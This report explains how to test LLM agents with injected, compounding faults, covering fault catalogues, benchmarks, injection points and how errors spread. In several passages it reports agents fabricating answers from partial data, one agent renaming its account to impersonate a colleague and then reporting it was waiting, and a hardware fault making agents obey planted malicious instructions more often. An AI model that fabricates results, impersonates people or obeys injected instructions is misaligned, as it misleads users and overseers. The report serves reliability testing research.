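# How to evaluate AI agents under unannounced, compounding injected failures

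## What an injected-failure test is

An injected-failure test measures how an AI agent copes when parts of its environment break. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, breaks something on purpose without telling the agent, and records what it does next. This report covers the harder versions, in which several things break in one run and each makes the next one worse. The method comes from testing fault-tolerant computers, and researchers began applying it to language-model agents around 2025.

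### One run with two faults

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday and change her hotel booking to match. The agent calls the airline's booking tool, which the tester has altered to return "change confirmed" without updating the airline's records. The agent then successfully moves the hotel booking to Thursday. Before writing to the traveller, it opens her itinerary and finds a Tuesday flight and a Thursday hotel. It sends the flight change again, and this time the tester makes the call time out.

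The agent now has a harder problem than either fault would have caused alone. After an ordinary timeout, it could retry and look for the confirmation. But it has already seen one confirmation that meant nothing, so it has to check the itinerary again to find out whether the flight has moved. It also can't stop and leave the trip as it was, because the hotel booking has already moved. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent updates a support ticket and the reply is lost. Retrying may apply the update twice, while assuming it succeeded may hide the fact that it never happened.

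The *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A *tool* is any function the model can call, such as a search engine or a booking system. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs its loop, passes on its tool calls and handles retries. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the harness as part of the agent. In the booking run, if the harness retries timed-out calls by itself, the second fault may never reach the model, and the run survives it because of the harness. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested.

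The *trace* is the full record of a run: messages, tool calls, tool results and changes of state. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) logs the timing, inputs, outputs and status of each operation by an agent, model or tool. Here, one of the tool results is a false confirmation, so the tester also has to read the airline's records directly. Xu recorded what really happened at the target in a database separate from the agent system's own log. In the travel tasks in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a run passes only if the final state holds a confirmed reservation under the right passenger's name, whatever the agent wrote.

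*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the service delivered departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In the booking run, the first fault is the alteration that drops the write. It produces two errors, a stale Tuesday entry in the airline's records and a false belief in the agent. The failure would be a traveller with a Tuesday flight and a Thursday hotel when the agent finishes. This has not happened yet and may never happen, since the paper notes that many errors do not reach the outside of the system. If the agent still ends with the right bookings, that is *recovery*.

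The two faults also differ in how easily the agent can notice them. The timeout is *loud* because the agent can see that something failed, whereas the false confirmation is *silent*. Both are *injected faults*, which the tester introduced and recorded, so anyone reviewing the run knows what went wrong in the environment.

### From radiation chambers to Chaos Monkey

Engineers were deliberately causing faults in computers long before they tested AI agents this way. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997), explain that crashes are destructive, that errors can stay hidden for a long time, and that failures in large systems are particularly hard to recreate. Injecting the fault avoids the last problem. Some injectors they describe forced false signals onto a chip's pins. A Swedish tool called FIST placed a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed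 one processor to heavy-ion radiation and used the other as a reference. Software injectors were cheaper, and overwrote registers or memory instead. The typical set-up had an injector, a workload for the machine to run, a monitor to watch the effects and a controller to run the experiment.

Later work moved from hardware faults to software faults. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys this work, in which testers insert faults into programs to anticipate worst cases. One of the survey's themes is representativeness, meaning how closely injected faults resemble the ones that occur in practice, which is also a problem in agent testing.

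Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly disabled the company's live servers during the business day while engineers stood by. The company compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to find out whether the spare holds air and whether you remember how to fit it. A companion program, Latency Monkey, added delays to traffic between services.

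*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned failure injection into an experimental method. Engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, which at Netflix was the number of video streams users start each second. They predict that it will hold steady in both a control group and an experimental group, introduce a fault for the experimental group only, and look for a difference. In one hypothetical experiment, they select a small share of users, fail every request those users make to the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, and check that they start about as many videos as the control group.

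Basiri and colleagues also cite a study that attributed 92 percent of catastrophic system failures to mishandled non-fatal errors. If that figure is close to typical, the response to a breakage deserves at least as much testing as the breakage itself. They also describe a failure at Netflix that resembles the agent case. A service returned a temporary error, a cache stored it by mistake, and other clients making the same request then received the stored error.

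Researchers have since used this design to test language-model agents. Iannillo, in *ChaosLLM* (2025), put a thin layer of code between the model and its tools that could make a tool unreachable, slow or unresponsive, or make it return wrong results, and ran 225 short trials. *AgentCheck* (2026) also sits between the agent and its tools, recording each tool call and changing the response before the agent reads it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults into the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. These include errors in content, timing and format, so the agent has to interpret what it reads as well as cope with interruptions. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in the messages that agents send one another.

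### What changes when the system chooses its own next step

Much of the older method carries over. The injector still sits between the system and the things it depends on, and injection still makes failure conditions controllable and repeatable. *When Messages Go Wrong* gives this as its reason for using injection. The control group becomes the *clean run*, in which the same agent does the same task with no injected failures.

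Netflix wanted its engineers to adapt to Chaos Monkey, and according to Basiri and colleagues, they came to handle the loss of a server routinely. But an evaluator who wants to know how an agent handles unfamiliar failures doesn't want developers to prepare it for the particular faults in the test, because a good score may then reflect little more than that preparation.

A deeper difference is that the agent decides what to do next, and so decides which evidence it will see. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agents shape the information available to them by choosing which sources to query, and that each step's output becomes the next step's input. In the booking run, the agent discovered the false confirmation only because it opened the itinerary. Another agent might have skipped that step,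 told the traveller that all was well, and finished without seeing an error message. It would also have missed the timeout, because it would have had no reason to send the second request.

An agent can also avoid a fault by accident. When Iannillo made a tool hang for the whole run, 15 of 45 runs still ended with the right answer, and in all 15 the model never called that tool. The tasks were small, such as converting 150 euros to dollars at a stated rate, and the model did the calculation itself. These runs count as successes under a fault, but they don't show how the model handles a tool that hangs.

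Earlier fault-injection tests had a similar problem. Hsueh and colleagues report that many faults injected into system libraries went undetected because programs seldom ran the affected code. Those testers supplied the workload and could change it, but an agent chooses part of its own workload. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) aimed two of its faults at tools that a correct solution uses, but these took effect in only 71 and 74 percent of their trials. The experimenters excluded every trial in which no fault fired, which left 1,694 of 1,920.

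Wang and colleagues add three ways in which agents complicate the standard remedies:

- A conventional program repeats a request exactly, so the receiving system can recognise the duplicate by its key. A model writes the request afresh, perhaps in different words, and the key may no longer match.
- An integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but an intact item can still be false, like the "change confirmed" message in the agent's context.
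- Restoring the agent to an earlier point does not undo what it has done elsewhere. The hotel stays on Thursday.

### Two meanings of "compounding"

When people say that an agent's errors compound, they usually mean that its chance of completing a task without error falls with each added step. If a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is *pⁿ*. At 0.98 per step, the chance of getting twenty steps right is about 0.67, so an agent that gets one step in fifty wrong fails about a third of its twenty-step tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) does the same calculation for a hundred steps at 99 percent accuracy and gets 36.6 percent.

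The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so a mistake at step 3 doesn't change the chance of one at step 4. It also assumes that no mistake is repaired. Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His version assumes a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. It fit the data of the time well, which he took as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

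The curve describes reasonably well how success falls with length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 36 pairings of model and task, and this geometric one fitted best in 28. In the rest, success followed a threshold shape, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then dropping sharply.

Multiplying the success rates of single steps can badly mispredict success on whole tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on separate subtasks and on chains of twenty. The models completed 74 percent of the chains, 33 percentage points more than multiplying the subtask results would predict. Some of that gap comes from the set-up. The 74 percent excludes chains that no model ever passed, and including them lowers the figure to 61 percent. The grader also checks only the final result and the earlier results that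 later steps depend on, so an agent can pass without completing all twenty subtasks. The formula also assumes that errors are never repaired, which isn't always true. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split its task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way. For any ordinary error rate, the formula would put the chance of success near zero.

Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion but argues that curves of success against task length can't show whether it is right. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half the tasks, which are easy, and gets each step right with probability 0.96 on the other half. The average per step is 0.98, but the success rate at twenty steps is about 72 percent, not the 67 percent that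 a probability of 0.98 on every task would give. The risk also appears to fall over time, because more and more of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk falls within a task or only appears to fall because some tasks are easier than others.

Compounding can also mean that faults make each other worse, and this is the meaning that matters for these tests. *Compounding faults* are two or more faults in one run whose joint effect depends on their order, their overlap or a shared cause. In the booking run, the false confirmation led the agent to move the hotel, which made leaving the flight unchanged more harmful. It also meant that the agent could no longer rely on the tool's next success message. If the timeout had come on the first call and the false confirmation on the retry, the agent might never have checked the itinerary. Per-step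 success rates don't capture these effects, so the tester has to inject the faults in the same run to observe them.

### What the test can answer

An ordinary success rate is the share of tasks that end well. Wan and colleagues observe that a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish an agent that recovered from an authentication error from one that never encountered an error. An agent whose tools have always worked may therefore score very well without having shown that it can recover. An injected-failure test checks whether the agent notices that something is wrong, stops the damage from spreading, and either reaches the right final state or honestly reports that it has not.

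Gupta's results suggest what such a test can add. He compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with one that also reflects on its failures. On tasks in their original wording, the two had almost the same pass rate (97.5 and 96.3 percent). With faults injected, the simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered (81 percent) and the reflective one from 35 of 52 (67 percent). This difference is much larger, but with only about fifty faults per agent it could be due to chance, and the models are now old.

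Xu's experiment separately tests two abilities that a success rate would combine, avoiding repeated actions and establishing whether an action happened. He replayed stored model outputs through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, and crashed it after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. A version that could suppress duplicates but could not check the target afterwards never repeated an action, but it left all 100 known cases of this kind unresolved, with no record of whether the action had happened.

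Hsueh and colleagues noted in 1997 that fault injection studies only the faults that the tester emulates and cannot provide a mean time between failures. A tester who makes one call in five fail learns how the agent behaves when calls fail, but can learn how often calls will fail in service only from records of real use.

The tester chooses the faults, decides where each one enters, combines them in a *fault schedule* that fixes what breaks and when, and keeps all of this from the agent. The tester then runs the task many times with and without the faults, scores the final state and the trace, and compares the two sets of runs. Finally, the tester works out what conclusions the scores support, partly by trying *held-out faults* that the agent's developers never saw.

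## Choosing which faults to inject

The overall score in an injected-failure test depends heavily on which faults the tester picks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents with a locked database in some runs and with tools that returned only part of their data in others. The agents ended by stating a wrong answer as fact in 6.1 percent of the locked-database runs and 38.3 percent of the partial-data runs. For the same agents, a test that used these two faults equally often would report about 22 percent, while a test with nine locked-database runs for every partial-data run would report about 9 percent. A tester therefore needs a reason for including each fault, and should start by asking what the agent should do when it encounters that fault.

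### Four kinds of fault and the right response to each

Faults can be loud or silent, and transient or persistent, which gives four combinations. A loud fault produces an error message or a timeout, while a silent fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete. A transient fault clears after a retry or a short time, while a persistent fault stays until someone repairs it or the agent works around it.

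| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | A server replies that it is temporarily unavailable. The agent should wait and retry. | A server replies that the tool no longer exists. The agent should switch to another tool, or stop and report if there isn't one. |
| **Silent** | A tool returns a negative stock count once. The agent should notice, retry and compare the results. | A tool returns a negative stock count every time. The agent should notice, verify the figure elsewhere, or stop and report. |

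The agent can often tell from a loud fault's error which column the fault is in. Code 503 means a service is temporarily unavailable, and code 410 means something has been permanently removed. A silent fault gives no such hint, so the agent has to repeat the call. If the second result is different and sensible, the fault was probably transient. If the second result is the same, the agent still needs another source, because a broken tool can return the same wrong result twice. If the call changes something, as in the booking run, the agent should check the records before repeating it.

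Kaynar and colleagues wrote similar rules for a second model that supervised their agents. The supervisor should advise one or two retries after a timeout and none after a refused permission. After partial data, it should advise one retry, and the agent should then treat the data as unavailable. If the agent has no other way to proceed, the correct outcome under these rules is to report the problem honestly.

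Agents need all of these responses because a remedy for one kind of fault may do nothing for another. *AgentCheck* added automatic retries to the weakest of its five agents, and its pass rate on timeouts rose from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. On scenarios with stale data, the same agent passed only 3 or 4 in 10 with every remedy tested.

### How much harder silent faults are

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built around the four combinations. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each task appears once without a fault and once with each kind of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases.

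A task starts as a graph whose nodes are tool calls and whose arrows show where one call's output feeds into the next. The researchers list every valid route through the graph, including routes that use substitute tools. A language model then turns the graph into an ordinary request, and a second model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone. The researchers keep the task only if the reconstruction matches the original.

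A quarter of the tasks require a fixed sequence of tool calls with no substitutes. In another quarter, the agent can replace a tool with another tool or a short series of steps. In the third quarter, whole chains of tools can replace each other, and the last quarter combines several of these alternatives. Because the researchers know every route, they can tell whether an agent took a valid detour and how many calls it wasted. If a fault persists in a task with no substitutes, no detour exists, so the agent should stop and report the fault.

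To keep agents from missing a fault by luck, ToolMaze also injects the fault into whichever tool the agent calls first when several can do the same job. The other tools keep working, so the agent encounters the fault but can still do the job with one of them.

Zhu and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of runs with a fault in which the agent retried, switched or stopped as the situation required, whether or not it went on to finish the task. Across nine models, with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, the rates were about:

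- 81 percent for loud transient faults
- 38 percent for loud persistent faults
- 28 percent for silent transient faults
- 18 percent for silent persistent faults

The fall of around 37 percent under silent faults in the paper's abstract is the average difference in recovery rate, in percentage points. The rate dropped from about 60 percent to about 23 percent, so agents lost well over half of their recoveries. The comparison between the two transient faults is the most informative. A retry fixes both, so most of the 54-point gap between them presumably comes from agents that didn't notice anything wrong.

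*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured more directly whether agents notice faults. It ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. In each faulty trial, the experimenters planned one timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or corrupted value. A corrupted value kept its type and shape, but a number might change by 20 to 60 percent, or a list might lose an item. A separate model, which didn't know whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

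Agents raised a problem in 91.3 percent of 936 trials with a loud fault and 58.8 percent of 374 trials with a corrupted value. They also raised one in 26.8 percent of 306 trials in which the call worked properly, so some of the 58.8 percent may reflect a general tendency to raise problems. The rates for the three loud faults were within a point of one another even though these faults call for different responses, which suggests that agents were reacting to the error message itself.

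The judging model assessed only what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86 percent of the trials that both had labelled. The silent faults also varied in how easy they were to detect. An agent can reject a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank, but a share price that is 20 percent too high may look ordinary. The 58.8 percent figure therefore depends partly on how many of the corrupted values an agent could have caught.

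These silent faults had little effect on the final state of the environment. Trials with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4 percent of the time, close to the 63.3 percent rate at which two clean runs matched each other. The faults changed what the agent read but not the underlying records, so the damage was mostly in what the agent told the user, which a tester who checked only the final state would have missed.

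*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be a much larger drop in performance. In its 327 retail tasks, an agent must search 1,665 tools for the ones it needs. The researchers replaced some useful tools with versions that returned an error, returned nonsense (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund) or did a different job. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 percent of the tasks with no tools replaced and 11.36 percent in the harshest condition.

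Silent faults don't explain most of that fall. GPT-5.4 solved around 30 percent in the standard condition, which left one or two routes to the answer regardless of their length. It solved 11 percent in the harshest condition, which left only the longest route. The further drop therefore reflects the length of the detour.

To isolate the effect of silence, Liu and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which the same tools stayed broken and only the way they failed changed. Silent faults gave the lowest accuracy for every model compared. The traces suggest this may be because agents reuse the bad values. After calling a silently broken tool, agents passed its value into a later call in 42.2 percent of cases, but they never did this with an error message.

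### Made-up answers

An agent that cannot finish a task can still fail safely by saying so. To measure how often agents do this, Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, a real database, a local web server and a command line. They injected nine types of fault and designed an alternative route for each task. A grading model compared every final answer with the known truth and marked it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6 percent of answers were correct, 37.1 percent were honest failures and 17.3 percent were fabrications.

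When the operating system refused access to a file, agents failed honestly in 78.1 percent of runs and fabricated in 15.3 percent. They fabricated most often when given partial data, in 38.3 percent of runs. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

The researchers also tested whether the returned content caused the difference by keeping the fault in the same place and changing only what the tool sent back. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with a plain refusal. The content mattered less for the smallest model, which fabricated in 37 percent of runs with partial data and 33 percent with a refusal.

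"Fabrication" is a broad label here. The agent with the sales table correctly added up the rows it received, but it wrongly assumed the table was complete. That weakness is different from inventing a number after an error message and needs a different remedy. The researchers' supervising model, helped by code that checked whether figures in the answer appeared in tool results, cut fabrication overall from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from incomplete rows agrees with the rows the agent saw. A catalogue should therefore include both refusals and partial results, and the tester should report them separately.

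### Whether larger models cope better

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tested two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses. Injected faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

The subtitle's claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Both models come from the same family, and the results are uncertain enough that either could have a modest advantage. They also scored almost the same without faults (8.37 for the larger, 8.13 for the smaller), so the experiment hardly compared a strong model with a weak one on these tasks.

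Across the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success on clean tasks but only 4.88 points in recovery. This supports the idea that fault handling improves with size more slowly than ordinary performance does. However, the models came from several developers and also differed in age and training, so size may not be the cause.

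Extra reasoning didn't clearly help either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, versions of models that reason at length before acting detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions of the same models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about as often.

Agents with similar recovery rates can still fail in different ways. Kaynar and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6 percent of faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9 percent, but Haiku fabricated in 19.0 percent and DeepSeek in 5.5 percent. Scores from runs without faults don't reveal this difference. Newer models have since replaced many of the models tested, so testers need to measure these rates again for any agent in use today.

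### Making the catalogue realistic

One way to choose faults is to count the failures that have occurred in real projects. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* draws on discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. After filtering, 57,240 discussions remained. A language model sorted these by type of failure and by persistence, and two researchers checked a sample of 117, with a third settling disagreements. This gave 13,824 usable failures, and the paper's injector draws each kind of fault in proportion to its share of them.

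Of the resulting failures, 71.2 percent are explicit errors, 19.1 percent are silently wrong or invalid content, and 9.7 percent are delays or calls that never return. Most failures (91.3 percent) are permanent, fewer than 1 percent are transient, and the rest are intermittent.

Some of this imbalance comes from relying on public bug reports. People rarely report a glitch that disappeared when they tried again, and they can't report a wrong value they didn't notice. The researchers accept that public reports favour persistent, reproducible failures, so they call their mix a stress profile. An organisation with its own incident records could correct some of the bias by adding failures that its monitoring caught but its users never saw.

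Drawing faults in realistic proportions also leaves rare ones almost untested. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired in the experiment were transient or came and went, which is far too few to show how the agents handled them. A better plan is to inject every type often enough to measure it and apply the proportions afterwards. If *w<sub>f</sub>* is the share of real incidents that involve fault *f*, and *s<sub>f</sub>* is the agent's success rate under that fault, its expected success rate across incidents is

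Σ *w<sub>f</sub>* *s<sub>f</sub>*

The tester can then change the weights as new incident records arrive, without running the agent again.

Realism also depends on how the tester produces the fault. Suppose the tester wants the agent to find a file that it can't open. The tester can remove the permission to open the file and let the operating system produce the error. Every tool then runs into the same problem, and restoring the permission fixes it. Intercepting the call and returning the words "permission denied" is easier, but it only imitates the symptom. An agent that investigates will see that the file's settings look normal. Another tool may open the file, and no repair by the agent will stop the message.

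Kaynar and colleagues used real permission faults instead of canned error messages, so an agent could fix them if allowed to. They normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while that of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from zero to 4.2 percent. With imitated errors, the two agents would have scored about equally poorly. The tester has to decide in advance whether to allow such repairs, because in many workplaces overriding a permission is worse than failing the task.

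Breaking the cause takes more work and is harder to repeat exactly. Of the nine fault types in that experiment, the real system produced only three, and one of those only in part. The injector simulated the other six in the form the real component would have used, such as SQLite's own message for a locked database. This seems a reasonable compromise for faults the agent can't investigate or repair.

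### Admitting a fault to the catalogue

Some planned faults never fire, as in Iannillo's runs with a hanging tool and in 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues. A fault can also fire and change nothing. The fault that truncates data had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired, often because the result was a single row or already an error. The tester has to check for both kinds of run before concluding that an agent survived a fault.

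*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* ran an automatic check on every task before collecting any data. The check confirmed that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, that the same inputs reproduced the same fault, and that corruption changed the returned value but not the underlying records. The injector itself also needs a check. The MCP researchers sent tool calls through theirs with all faults switched off and found no significant effect on the results.

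The tester should also know a route to the right answer that avoids the fault, or know that none exists and that the agent ought to stop. Liu and colleagues calculated the possible routes for every task and always left at least one open. In about 80 percent of GPT-5.4's failed runs with replaced tools, the model ended by saying that it couldn't find the answer. Because every task had a solution, as stated in the prompt, they could rule out the possibility that the model was correctly reporting an impossible task.

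A silent fault must also leave the agent some way to discover it. In one *AgentCheck* scenario, the agent has to find India's current population but receives the 2011 census figure, labeled with its year. Three of the five agents presented the old figure as current, and the other two gave a 2024 figure. The fault was fair because the agents could see the year. Without the year or a second source, an agent could pass only by luck or by already knowing the answer. Testers may still want to inject undetectable faults to see how far the damage spreads, but they shouldn't use them to score how well an agent notices problems.

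Finally, the tester should remove the fault and run a known good solution, which should reach the same final state as if the fault had never occurred. If it doesn't, the fault has left something behind, such as a locked record or a stored error message. A fault that the catalogue lists as transient may then be persistent in practice, as when the cache at Netflix kept serving an error after the original problem had ended. Leftover damage can also spoil the next run, which is a good reason to build a fresh environment each time, as Kaynar and colleagues do. If the agent is supposed to repair a persistent fault, the tester should make the repair by hand and confirm that it works.

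### Failures nobody thought of

A catalogue can only contain failures that someone has imagined or recorded. Basing it on incidents has limited benefit, because someone still has to sort the incidents into types and write code to reproduce each type. The MCP researchers sorted theirs into six types, and their injector can't cut a response short, leave out part of a result or rename a parameter. This is a serious gap, because Kaynar and colleagues found that partial results caused more fabrication than any other fault they tried.

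One option is to inject faults at random. Software testers have long done this with *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds a system large numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs. For an agent, the program can delete fields from tool results, swap values, repeat old responses or cut replies off at arbitrary points. The tester doesn't have to foresee the resulting failures. But many random changes have no effect, and the tester hasn't worked out the right response to the ones that do. Scoring therefore has to rely on general requirements, such as that the agent does no harm and either reaches the correct final state or reports that it hasn't. When a random change causes an interesting failure, the tester can put it through the admission checks and add it to the catalogue.

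Testers can also replay real incidents, which preserve details they would be unlikely to invent, such as a service that returns good data for some customers and last week's data for others. But a recording contains responses only to the calls made during the incident. *AgentCheck* replays responses recorded from a clean run and sends calls to the live tools once the agent departs from the recording. If a tester replayed an incident this way, an agent that investigated the problem more thoroughly would soon reach live tools that were working normally, and the simulated incident would end. To keep it going, the tester would have to rebuild the system in its broken state.

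## Choosing where a fault enters and following how it spreads

How much harm a fault does depends partly on where it enters. An agent can compare a wrong figure from a search tool with another source, but it may have no reason to check the same figure in its own notes.

To inject a fault, the tester usually places an *interceptor* between the agent and something it depends on. The interceptor is software that lets most traffic through and changes selected parts of it. The agent's code stays the same, so the tester examines the system its developers would deploy.

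### Points of entry

Faults can enter through the model's responses. Most agents reach their model over the internet through an HTTP client, the software that sends requests to a web address and receives the replies. AgentChaos, a toolkit by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), modifies this client while the agent is running and can replace a reply before the harness reads it. AgentBreak runs outside the agent's program as a local relay. The tester changes the model's address in the settings to the relay's address, and the relay forwards requests and injects faults. With either tool, the harness might receive only the first 30 percent of an answer. It adds the fragment to the conversation, and at the next step the model reads it as its own earlier output.

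An injected fault has to imitate a real one at the level where the harness looks for errors. AgentChaos's sample trace shows an injected server error as a line of text in a reply's content. A real server error carries a status code, which many harnesses respond to by retrying automatically. If an injected error arrives only as text, those harnesses won't retry, and the system will look more fragile than it is.

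**Tool calls and results.** An interceptor can change the agent's request or the tool's result. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes requests, for example by swapping two coordinates, so that a working tool returns a correct result for the wrong input. Gupta's injector changes what the agent gets back. It decides at random, at each call, whether to inject a fault. If it does, it either returns an error message without running the tool or runs the tool and alters the result. An error message in this design always means that nothing happened, so the agent can always retry safely. After a real timeout, the tool may already have run. To reproduce that uncertainty, the tester needs a fault that runs the tool and then withholds the reply.

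**Stored state.** Some agents keep a long-term memory, which the tester can edit directly. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes several such edits, all of which the agent reads as its own earlier notes. One changes a shopper's preference from black running shoes to red. Another restores an old preference for economy flights and deletes the newer one for business class. A third distorts a summary so that a customer who returned faulty headphones for a refund appears to want a replacement.

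**Messages between agents.** In *When Messages Go Wrong*, an interceptor can drop, delay, duplicate or alter a message after one agent writes it and before the next agent reads it. Jia and colleagues also change only the message's route, by returning it to its sender, copying it many times or delivering it to the wrong agents. The receiving agent sees an ordinary message or nothing at all. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) record each injected fault on the trace entry for the operation it affected, so the tester can follow its consequences from there.

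**Hardware.** The chips that run the model can also fail. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers the model learned in training, and left it damaged for the whole run. They flipped two because the error correction in modern graphics chips can repair only one. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built an injector that can introduce a fault anywhere in the model at any moment while it produces an answer. The agent receives no sign of the fault, and a damaged weight affects every later step. Both methods need access to the model's memory, so a tester can't use them on a model that a company offers only over the internet.

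### What hardware faults do to an agent

Rubey and colleagues compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with about 2,400 clean ones. The faults mostly did modest damage to task results. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy on smart-home commands fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent.

In a benchmark where agents work over several turns, the researchers tracked two visible kinds of error. In runs with malformed tool calls, agents using two Qwen models still completed the task about a quarter of the time, but agents using a Granite model did so only 3.3 percent of the time. They recovered by noticing that the intended change hadn't happened, or by comparing the call with the tool's specification. In other runs, the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. No agent recovered from this, partly because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Across all the benchmarks,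 faults increased the amount of output by 38 percent, and almost all of the extra text came from runs with this repetition.

A few faults left the agent fluent but wrong, for example by making it misread a number, and averages can hide such cases. Across all the faults, agents were about as likely as before to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. The researchers then took one fault that had made an agent obey such instructions and repeated it across the whole benchmark. Attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time, up from 31 percent, while performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Because they chose this fault for its effect, the result shows how much harm one damaged weight can do, but not how often such harm occurs.

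### How one wrong value grows

In another invented example, an agent manages a shop's supplies, and the tester alters one reply from the inventory tool so that it shows 12 boxes of paper instead of 120. The error can then grow in four steps:

1. The wrong value enters the agent's context, and the agent concludes that paper is running low.
2. The agent copies the value into a later call, ordering 108 boxes to bring the stock back to 120.
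3. The call changes stored state. The supplier now has an order for 108 boxes, and the agent writes "12 in stock, 108 on order" in a shared spreadsheet.
4. Before finishing, the agent opens the spreadsheet to check its work, sees the 12 and takes it as confirmation.

By this point the inventory tool is working again, and calling it again would reveal the mistake. But the agent has a tool result, an order and a spreadsheet that all agree because they derive from the same altered reply, so together they are no better evidence than that reply alone. A check can reveal the mistake only if it uses a source that the fault hasn't affected.

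Wang and colleagues found similar chains in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems without injected faults. The original error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through a run and passed through five recorded steps before the failure became visible. In 74 runs, agents reused the wrong belief or plan. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. When agents responded to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

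These figures probably make agents look worse than they are, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. In 92 of the runs, no agent changed a shared or outside system, so the sample provides little evidence about the last two steps of the chain when the stored state lies outside the agents. Evaluators can inject faults to produce more of those cases.

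Wang and colleagues describe one run, from another collection, in which an agent changed a shared system. The agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

### How errors pass between agents

When agents work together, they may correct one another's errors or repeat them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a way to tell which has happened. An agent has adopted a false statement only if its output relies on the statement, so quoting it doesn't count. The group has reached a false consensus when adoption passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds.

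Errors don't always grow as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured factual inconsistency along chains of three agents. The average inconsistency score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

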